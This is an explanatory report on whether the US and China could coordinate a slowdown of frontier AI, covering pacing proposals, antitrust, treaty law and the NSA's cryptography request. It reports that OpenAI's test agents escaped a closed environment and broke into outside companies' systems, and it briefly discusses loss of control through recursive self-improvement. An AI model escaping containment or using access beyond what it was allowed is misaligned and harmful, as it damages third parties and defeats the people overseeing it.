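# US-China relations and an internationally coordinated slowdown of frontier AI

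## What a coordinated slowdown of AI would mean

In a coordinated slowdown of AI, several companies or countries hold back work on the most advanced AI systems, each on condition that the others do too. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, three American companies that compete to build such systems, all said publicly that development needed to slow down, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported. Their proposals depend on rivals slowing as well. Some of those rivals are in China, so whether a slowdown can happen depends partly on relations between the United States and China.

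### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a company sets by training the program on data. Training takes compute, the processing power of many thousands of specialised chips. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, that the training takes. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on the makers of models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Compute appeals to people who want to limit AI because it can be counted and comes from hardware that somebody has to buy, house and power.

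The United States also holds China back on hardware already, through export controls, which are American and allied rules that restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. But AI capabilities can spread without chip sales, through open-weight models and distillation. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which cheaply passes on part of the other model's ability. Both matter for a slowdown because if a company holds back, its competitors may catch up by learning from its last model. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation in the summer of 2026, while the company maintained that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

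Most of the urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of it. In *When AI builds itself* (June 4, 2026), Anthropic described the end point as a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor. It said that nobody had reached that point but reported a partial version. By May, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In a recurring test of making a small training program run faster, Claude improved from a roughly 3-fold speedup to a 52-fold one in under a year. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

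The models' judgement about what to try next lagged behind. Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had chosen badly, and a second Claude, acting as judge, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researchers had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, but an outside estimate points the same way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot readily stop them. Anthropic worries that faults that are rare in today's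 models could compound as each generation builds the next.

### Pause, pacing, ban and safety rule

People who argue about slowing AI often run four different things together.

A pause temporarily stops a defined kind of frontier development, such as all training runs above a set number of FLOP. Someone then has to decide when work may resume. Pacing lets development continue but limits how fast capabilities advance, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei, who has done much to popularize the term "pacing", wrote in the September 2026 essay that set out his plan that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

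A ban on one kind of system or one use needs no end date and does not slow work outside its scope. The international agreement that Amodei considers most feasible is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons. A safety rule requires developers to test, audit or report, and slows them only because those tasks take time. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes measures of this kind, namely a national framework modelled on state safety laws and a stronger CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre. Neither sets a limit on the speed of development.

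A pacing rule differs from a safety rule in that delay is its purpose. If a company could finish every required check overnight, a safety rule would delay it by only one day, but a true pacing rule would delay it as long as before. Amodei describes pacing as ensuring that companies take adequate time to align their models (make them pursue what their developers intend) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm this. A quick enough company could meet that standard without slowing at all, so his definition does not clearly separate pacing from a safety rule. Other parts of his plan do limit speed, so the word "pacing" covers a range of policies, some much stricter than others.

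On November 30, 2026, Anthropic adopted a very mild form of pacing. Once it has trained a model that goes beyond the existing frontier, the company will now wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. This differs from a pause because training continues, with help from older models, and from a ban because the restricted use is allowed after the 14 days. It is also more than a safety rule that happens to slow development, since Anthropic could not shorten the wait by testing faster. The policy is unilateral and applies regardless of what Anthropic's rivals do.

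A rough calculation shows how mild the rule is. If AI help nearly doubles the speed of progress, as METR found, then 14 days without it would yield about as much progress as seven days with it, a loss of one week per model. The real loss is probably smaller, because the previous model stays in use. It would be larger if a new model sped up research far more than its predecessor had, but it could never exceed 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. After the announcement he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of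 full self-improvement from the dangerous level. At 14 days each, the rule would delay reaching that level by at most 84 days.

Amodei himself recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reported in June that both companies were releasing new models roughly every four to six weeks. If each of those counted as a frontier model, a 60-day wait would keep a model from working on its immediate successor at all, while a 14-day wait would only make it join late. Amodei defends the shorter wait by arguing that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work on the next one immediately, and he says Anthropic may lengthen it.

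### How the idea reached governments

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. This was a pause in the strict sense, with a threshold and a duration. No leading laboratory observed it. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense then, because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and researchers could have learned little about dangerous AI from studying them. OpenAI instead called that year for an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to limit how fast AI capability grows.

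In a post on June 4, 2026, Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described Anthropic as the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if developers had systems to verify each other's restraint and others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A credible pause, it said, has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It argued that one laboratory could pause alone immediately, but that this would mostly change who is in front.

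Four days later, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist called for an international organisation that could coordinate action among the leading AI efforts, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026, *Built for broad benefit*). The same post puts an automated AI researcher first among the company's goals, and gives March 2028 as the date by which AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research. Altman and Pachocki see no contradiction, because they think people will need AI's help to solve alignment, but an automated researcher is also the technology most likely to make a slowdown necessary.

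Some doubted the June posts. Scientific American ran an article titled *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, and The Star pointed out that both companies had just filed preliminary applications to sell shares to the public. The timing may suggest a commercial motive, but later events do not settle the question. Anthropic listed in November, while OpenAI said it would hold off for the year as it continued its safety efforts. The Star also noted a change that reveals more about incentives. In February, Anthropic had divided its internal guidelines into two columns, one for what it will avoid even if others do not, and one for what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but will not give up alone.

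In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei later named the accident as one of two things that had convinced him to call for a slowdown. The other was that AI was speeding up AI research.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21. A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to back work with other countries on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI research done by AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stressed that the signatories were not asking any company to slow down at that point.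 They wanted the means to do so later. Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, did not know whether or when a deliberate slowdown would be necessary, but signed because he thought having no plan for one would be negligent.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures on the letter the day after its publication, and the number soon passed 1,300. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Despite this broad support among leaders, few employees signed: 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, according to one tally that used LinkedIn headcounts. Elon Musk's AI company was notably absent.

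Some critics thought the signatories had asked for too little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, called the text "softpedaling". He argued that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz granted much of this but defended the text's vagueness because it let people sign who agreed on little beyond the need to prepare.

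### Amodei's three steps

Pressure from inside the companies became public in early September. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned two days later and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei published his essay that same week.

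Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team from an outside body such as METR ongoing access like that of an employee, so that the team can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Bank supervisors who work inside banks are the precedent. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone and at once.
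2. Coordination among democracies. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

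He also explained how the extra time could be used, which he thinks the campaigners of 2023 could not do. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This depends on how productive safety research would be, and it is probably the weakest-supported part of the case, since nobody has yet shown how much an extra year would reduce the risk.

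Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed, according to CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026). Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. President Trump pushed back, and his administration did not want the country to lose its edge over China. On September 29 Trump and six AI companies instead signed a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight, so the accord sets safety rules but does not pace development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei saw the accord more favorably, as support for something close to his first step.

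### The second essay and Anthropic's own measures

By the end of November Amodei had moved from a plan to an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles. Three are safety rules that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and take in embedded evaluators. Only the other two concern speed. One is a limit meant to keep recursive self-improvement from becoming complete, and the other is pacing itself. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants federal law to set a floor that states may exceed, and he backs three bills on exports of chips and chipmaking machines. He also rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

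Anthropic's own measures went a little further than that language suggests. Besides the 14-day wait, the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if its safety and security work is not good enough by then. This is a small pause by one company on one model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems. The Straits Times also reported that Anthropic had delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

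A leading company can slow down somewhat by itself, and one has. But Mowshowitz, who supports much of the plan, doubts the strategy behind it. Anthropic hopes its example will lead competitors to adopt better safety practices. This works best when the company is ahead, so it has to keep racing to stay there. A company in that position can delay by weeks, but it would struggle to delay by the year or two that Amodei thinks would matter unless its competitors waited too.

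### Why the United States and China

Nearly all developers of frontier AI are American or Chinese. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company are American, and Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent. Most of the others near the frontier are Chinese, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, though estimates differ on how far behind they are. Anthropic has said that a meaningful pause must include laboratories "in multiple countries", which for now means the United States and China.

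The proposals have accordingly focused more narrowly on the United States and China. In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member, as reported in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In September, Amodei's third step concerned "authoritarian governments". By November he wrote only of China and welcomed the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with Beijing. Mowshowitz's pages on the July statement include the argument that a mechanism could start with just the United States and China, and that other countries would follow.

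In the November wording of the third step, Amodei wants Washington to pursue cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping export controls in place. The United States would be asking Beijing for restraint while restricting China's access to chips.

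## Why governments would have to deal with China

An American company can delay its own models, as Anthropic did in November, but it cannot do the five things needed to get China to delay as well: bind every American developer, negotiate with Beijing, offer it something it wants, monitor whether Chinese laboratories comply, and respond if they do not. A company faces a legal or practical obstacle to each, though some of these obstacles are weaker than they sound.

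### Binding the American developers

Beijing would gain little from a promise by Anthropic to slow down if OpenAI, Google and Meta could carry on. An offer to China has to cover them all, but US antitrust law makes it hard for the companies to promise one another to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits any "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" in restraint of trade among the states or with foreign nations. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, but a company that violates it risks a fine of up to $100 million, and an executive risks up to ten years in prison. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. Because the section covers trade with foreign nations, it could apply to a pact between OpenAI and DeepSeek as well as one between OpenAI and Google.

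However, the law applies only to agreements. A company can decide on its own to slow down without violating it, but may violate it by offering to slow down if a competitor does too, once the competitor accepts. The law therefore restricts unilateral slowdowns the least, although they also do the least to restrain rivals.

Good intentions are a poor defence under US antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society and rejected any "defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Shared safety tests would probably fare better, since companies can agree on tests and still compete. An agreement to cap how fast models improve looks much more like the engineers' rule, because it would limit competition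 itself.

The companies already face an antitrust lawsuit. On September 18, 2026, four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, but they do not claim that the safety worries are fake. Their evidence is almost entirely public statements. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the talk of a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. But the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel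 conduct alone does not make a conspiracy, so the plaintiffs need to show that one company's public support for another's plan amounted to accepting an offer.

The companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline indicates that the administration suspects them of wanting to keep out competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Even a waiver from Washington would leave European competition law in place, and *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the companies have nobody in Europe to ask for one.

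Existing law does give companies some openings to coordinate. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies to meet a threat to national defence, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, though private plaintiffs could still sue. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That may well be right about safety work, but an agreement on speed is riskier, and both openings depend on the executive branch anyway.

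### Negotiating and having something to offer

The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for an American citizen to deal with a foreign government "without authority of the United States" in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. If Amodei privately asked a Chinese ministry to limit training runs while Washington was refusing to discuss limits, that would come close to the Act's wording, though a conversation between researchers about testing methods would not. In practice the threat is small, since prosecutors have brought only two indictments, in 1803 and 1852, and neither led to a conviction. The Act also doesn't stop company heads from speaking in public. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both asked the UN Security Council, where China has a permanent seat, for shared rules on AI.

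The bigger problem is that a company has no authority to make the promises Beijing would want. Amodei can say what Anthropic will do, but he cannot speak for Google or the American military. A Chinese company would have the same trouble speaking for its government.

Companies also have little to offer China in exchange. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), looser chip controls were among Xi Jinping's top requests when he visited Washington in September. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives that decision to the president, and the Commerce Department issues the licences. Nvidia can lobby for a licence to sell chips to China but cannot issue one. Congress and the president also control tariffs and access to the American market.

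Anthropic has stressed how much depends on these decisions. In Senate testimony in December 2025, the company's head of national security policy called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). A company does control access to its own models and could in principle offer that, but since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies anywhere that are majority-owned by entities based in China.

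### Watching and responding

An American company can see who uses its models and can test the models that Chinese laboratories release, but it knows little about what those laboratories are training. Intelligence agencies can learn more, but Executive Order 13526 restricts classified information to people whom an agency has found eligible, who have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and who need the information for their work. An employee with a clearance might learn that a Chinese laboratory was cheating and still be unable to tell the company's board. The company would have to rely largely on the government's word when deciding whether to slow down or speed up again.

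If China broke a deal, a company could resume its own work or cut off Chinese customers. It could not impose sanctions, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a rival's computers. The threat to resume should still give a rival that is behind some reason to comply, but carrying it out would end the slowdown. A government could respond without ending the slowdown, for example by withdrawing chip licences or raising tariffs.

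Those responses strain relations with China. In the summer of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies during a dispute over whether they had distilled American models. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

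### How the United States could bind itself

Before trading anything for an American promise, Beijing would want to know how long it will last. That depends partly on its legal form.

| Form | Who has to agree | Who can end it | Does it bind AI companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators present | In practice, the president alone | Usually only once Congress passes a statute |
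| Executive agreement | The president | Any later president | Only where a statute already gives the president the power |
| Statute | Both houses and the president, or two thirds of both houses over a veto | Congress, by passing another statute | Yes |

A treaty is the hardest of these to enter, but not much harder to leave than an executive agreement. The Constitution contains no procedure for ending one. President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and in 1979 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge by members of Congress. President Trump took the United States out of a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019. Congress can try to prevent a withdrawal. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no president has yet tested that law in court.

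A treaty also may not bind AI companies directly. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaties bind the United States internationally without creating rules that American courts can enforce. A treaty limiting training compute would very likely be one of these, so Congress would have to pass a law before anyone could enforce the limit against a company such as OpenAI.

A president can make an executive agreement quickly because it does not need the Senate's approval, but a successor can drop it just as quickly. In 2018 President Trump abandoned the 2015 nuclear arrangement with Iran, which President Obama had not submitted to the Senate as a treaty. Signing an agreement with Beijing also would not give a president new power at home. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised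 it. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 could be another obstacle, because it requires a treaty or new legislation for commitments that limit American armaments "in a militarily significant manner". It is unclear whether a frontier model counts as an armament, but senators who disliked a deal would raise the question.

A statute is the most durable of the three in the United States, because no president can repeal it alone, but it cannot bind Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. Congress could address this by writing limits that take effect only when the president certifies that China has adopted matching ones, and that lapse if China drops them. Combined with a treaty or an executive agreement, such a law would bind American companies and give China a reason to keep its own limits.

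### The Sanders bill and the midterms

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. Either ban would bind all American developers at once, which they cannot lawfully do themselves. Until Beijing did something similar, the United States would be slowing down unilaterally.

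Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before, though it would still need Trump's signature.

The election did much less for an agreement with China. The new majority can pass bills and summon witnesses, but it cannot open negotiations with Beijing, and a treaty would still need votes from both parties. Negotiation remains up to Trump, who told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, Roytburg reports, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. That same week, Bessent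 proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The administration is evidently willing to talk to Beijing about incidents, but so far it has shown no interest in slowing AI development.

### Whether the companies could simply stop

Steven Sinofsky, who used to run Microsoft's Windows division, has objected that companies worried about what they are building could just stop. Antitrust law doesn't prevent this if each company decides alone, and companies have done it for short periods. Axios reported that OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again. Roytburg thinks this undercuts the industry's usual argument that it is in a race it cannot leave.

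Sinofsky's objection does undercut the argument when it comes to short stops. It is also a fair test of whether company leaders who call on governments to act mean it, since their companies give up very little by making that call. The objection shows that companies could do more by themselves than they have done. But a stop long enough to matter would require the other American companies to stop too, without agreeing to do so, and Chinese laboratories could keep working throughout.

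### The gap between expertise and authority

Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, points to another difficulty, an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Companies, universities and specialised safety groups hold much of the knowledge about frontier risks, while governments hold the authority to make policy and manage crises. Even with full authority, diplomats would struggle to write a useful limit if they could not tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one.

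The response to the Hugging Face break-in shows what people can do without governments. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that his team first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team then used an open-weight Chinese model, which Xiao identifies as one from the company Z.ai. Chinese technology helped contain an American accident without any diplomacy, because the model's developer had already released it for anyone to download. A slowdown is different because companies would have to hold something back, and someone would have to make sure they did.

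Xiao proposes strengthening technical capacity inside government rather than leaving the matter to companies, and setting up regular channels between officials and experts. The first step would be to designate contact points for AI emergencies in the relevant agencies. If Xiao is right, a negotiating team needs engineers from the laboratories, or from evaluators such as METR, alongside the diplomats. The engineers could explain what a limit would cover, but the diplomats would still have to agree on the limit.

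### Letting the laboratories police themselves

The US government has reportedly suggested a lighter arrangement, in which laboratories in both countries would "police themselves". The Trump administration already has a domestic model, the voluntary accord that six AI companies signed on September 29. Trump called it "morally binding", Basu reported, and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

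Self-policing could work for precautions that a company would want anyway, such as securing its systems against its own agents. It would work poorly for a limit on speed, because each company gains if it alone cheats. In the United States, a company that breaks its word at least risks exposure by its employees and the press, and then a lawsuit. Americans would be far less likely to learn that a Chinese laboratory had broken its word, and the Chinese may feel the same about American laboratories working on secret government projects. Even self-policing on both sides would need a government to propose it to Beijing, as Washington reportedly did.

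### What a government might do with the power

A government with the power to slow AI could instead use that power to hold back companies it dislikes, or to take over their work and race harder. Americans who worry about this can point to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

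The courts have split over this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a similar designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

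The dispute was about how the military may use a model, not how fast anyone may build one, and one can reasonably argue that elected officials rather than a supplier should decide what the armed forces do. Still, it is awkward for anyone who wants the same government to enforce restraint, because the government treated Anthropic as a danger after the company asked for limits. The court's reasoning adds to the worry, because developers keep models safe by influencing the models' behavior.

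The US government already has some secret control over the pace of AI releases. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of it. The secrecy is a drawback for an agreement with China, because Beijing cannot give Washington credit for restraint it cannot see and may reasonably suspect that the NSA is still using models withheld from the public.

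Companies still could not bind each other or bargain with Beijing, so the job would remain with governments. But these points favour a statute with published criteria and court review over the discretion of a president or an intelligence agency.

### The request to pause code-breaking research

In December 2026 it emerged that the American government had been trying to slow one kind of AI research at home. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they were progressing far faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption, which protects online banking and private messages. VandeHei writes that they had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute.

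The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt this research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report relayed in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA pushed back on the reports on December 8, so exactly what it asked for remains in dispute.

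If the reports are right, the agency made a request rather than issuing an order. It may have had little choice. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or produced or commissioned it, and a company's own discoveries do not obviously qualify. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that when Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, made a public statement on December 5, he reminded the companies of what they had promised in the September accord. The reported terms were also ambiguous. The NSA breaks codes itself, so research by a small team under its supervision might have continued as a government project.

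Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement the same day but did not announce a pause (Anthropic, 2026). The two companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They defended continued testing, arguing that it gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

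The companies wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so a Chinese laboratory could find them without stealing anything. A full American pause would have left less to steal, but it would not have slowed independent work in China. To ask Beijing for a matching pause, Washington would have had to describe the work it wanted stopped, which would have told Chinese researchers where to look. It would then have had to verify that the work had stopped, which is hard when the work involves only a few mathematicians and a model and satellites can detect little of it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the two governments had agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but the companies' statement mentions no approach to Beijing.

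On December 2 the NSA called for a faster switch to newer encryption, starting immediately. The newer encryption was designed to withstand quantum computers and does not have these weaknesses. Eight large technology companies backed the call. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now. Americans can replace their encryption without Beijing's consent, but they have no similar way to protect themselves if a Chinese laboratory loses control of a powerful AI system.

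## The argument that America must race because China will

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI say they would slow down if their rivals did. Many American officials draw a different lesson from the same rivalry, which is that the United States should keep going as fast as it can. They rarely set out their reasoning in full, but it needs roughly these premises:

1. China will not slow down if the United States does.
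2. China is close enough to overtake.
3. Coming second is worse than the added danger of going fast.
4. Racing builds a lead that the United States can later spend on safety.

Conclusion: the United States should not slow down alone.

The conclusion more or less follows from the first three premises. The idea that a country can use its lead to slow down later matters because it answers the worry that a country racing to stay ahead will never find a good moment to stop. If the idea is right, the danger of going fast is temporary.

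Even if all four premises are true, they count only against America slowing down alone, not against a slowdown that China joins or safety rules that cause little delay. People often use the argument against both.

### Who makes the argument, and what for

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this argument briefly on September 8, 2026, when he said that "the Chinese won't pause". He also warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez (2026) in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. But eight days later he was open to discussing "shared risks" with Chinese officials, as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. By November the two governments had a dialogue on model testing and serious incidents, which *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) says contained no commitment to slow down.

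Amodei made a much fuller version of the argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and that he could not see how anyone would convince them to stop. He saw a path only to "a slight moderation", in which democracies would hold China back for a few years by refusing to sell it chips and chipmaking machines. They could use that time to build AI more carefully while still moving fast enough to win comfortably. In his reply, *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz was dismayed that the head of the most responsible company could offer so little.

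In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) turned this into a policy programme. It argued that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in export controls and stopping Chinese laboratories from distilling American models. It also argued that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Bessent made a similar point to CNBC the same day, during a summit in Beijing. He said the American lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026).

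By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown in an essay that also asked Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. His view of Beijing had not softened, but his estimate of the danger had changed. In January he had called substantial slowing "fundamentally untenable". Now he wanted democracies to start limiting the pace among themselves while keeping the United States in the lead. He still opposes an American slowdown long enough to let China pass.

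On September 14, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was discussing Amodei's proposal on stage in Los Angeles when President Trump phoned, and Huang put the call on speaker. Trump called the idea of a slowdown a hoax and said it might benefit people who did not want American AI to advance, possibly including China. Huang replied that Trump was right and that they would not let it happen, according to *特朗普称AI减速是骗局，黄仁勋回应：您说得对* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. It was Trump who brought up China. Huang later told CBS that the United States should move "as fast as we can" but without releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*.

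Huang's main reason seems to be that he does not think the danger is real. He put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, a few weeks after saying that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). If the risk is zero, slowing down would be pointless even if China did it too, so he hardly needs the argument about China. By contrast, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% (in a post quoted in Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*).

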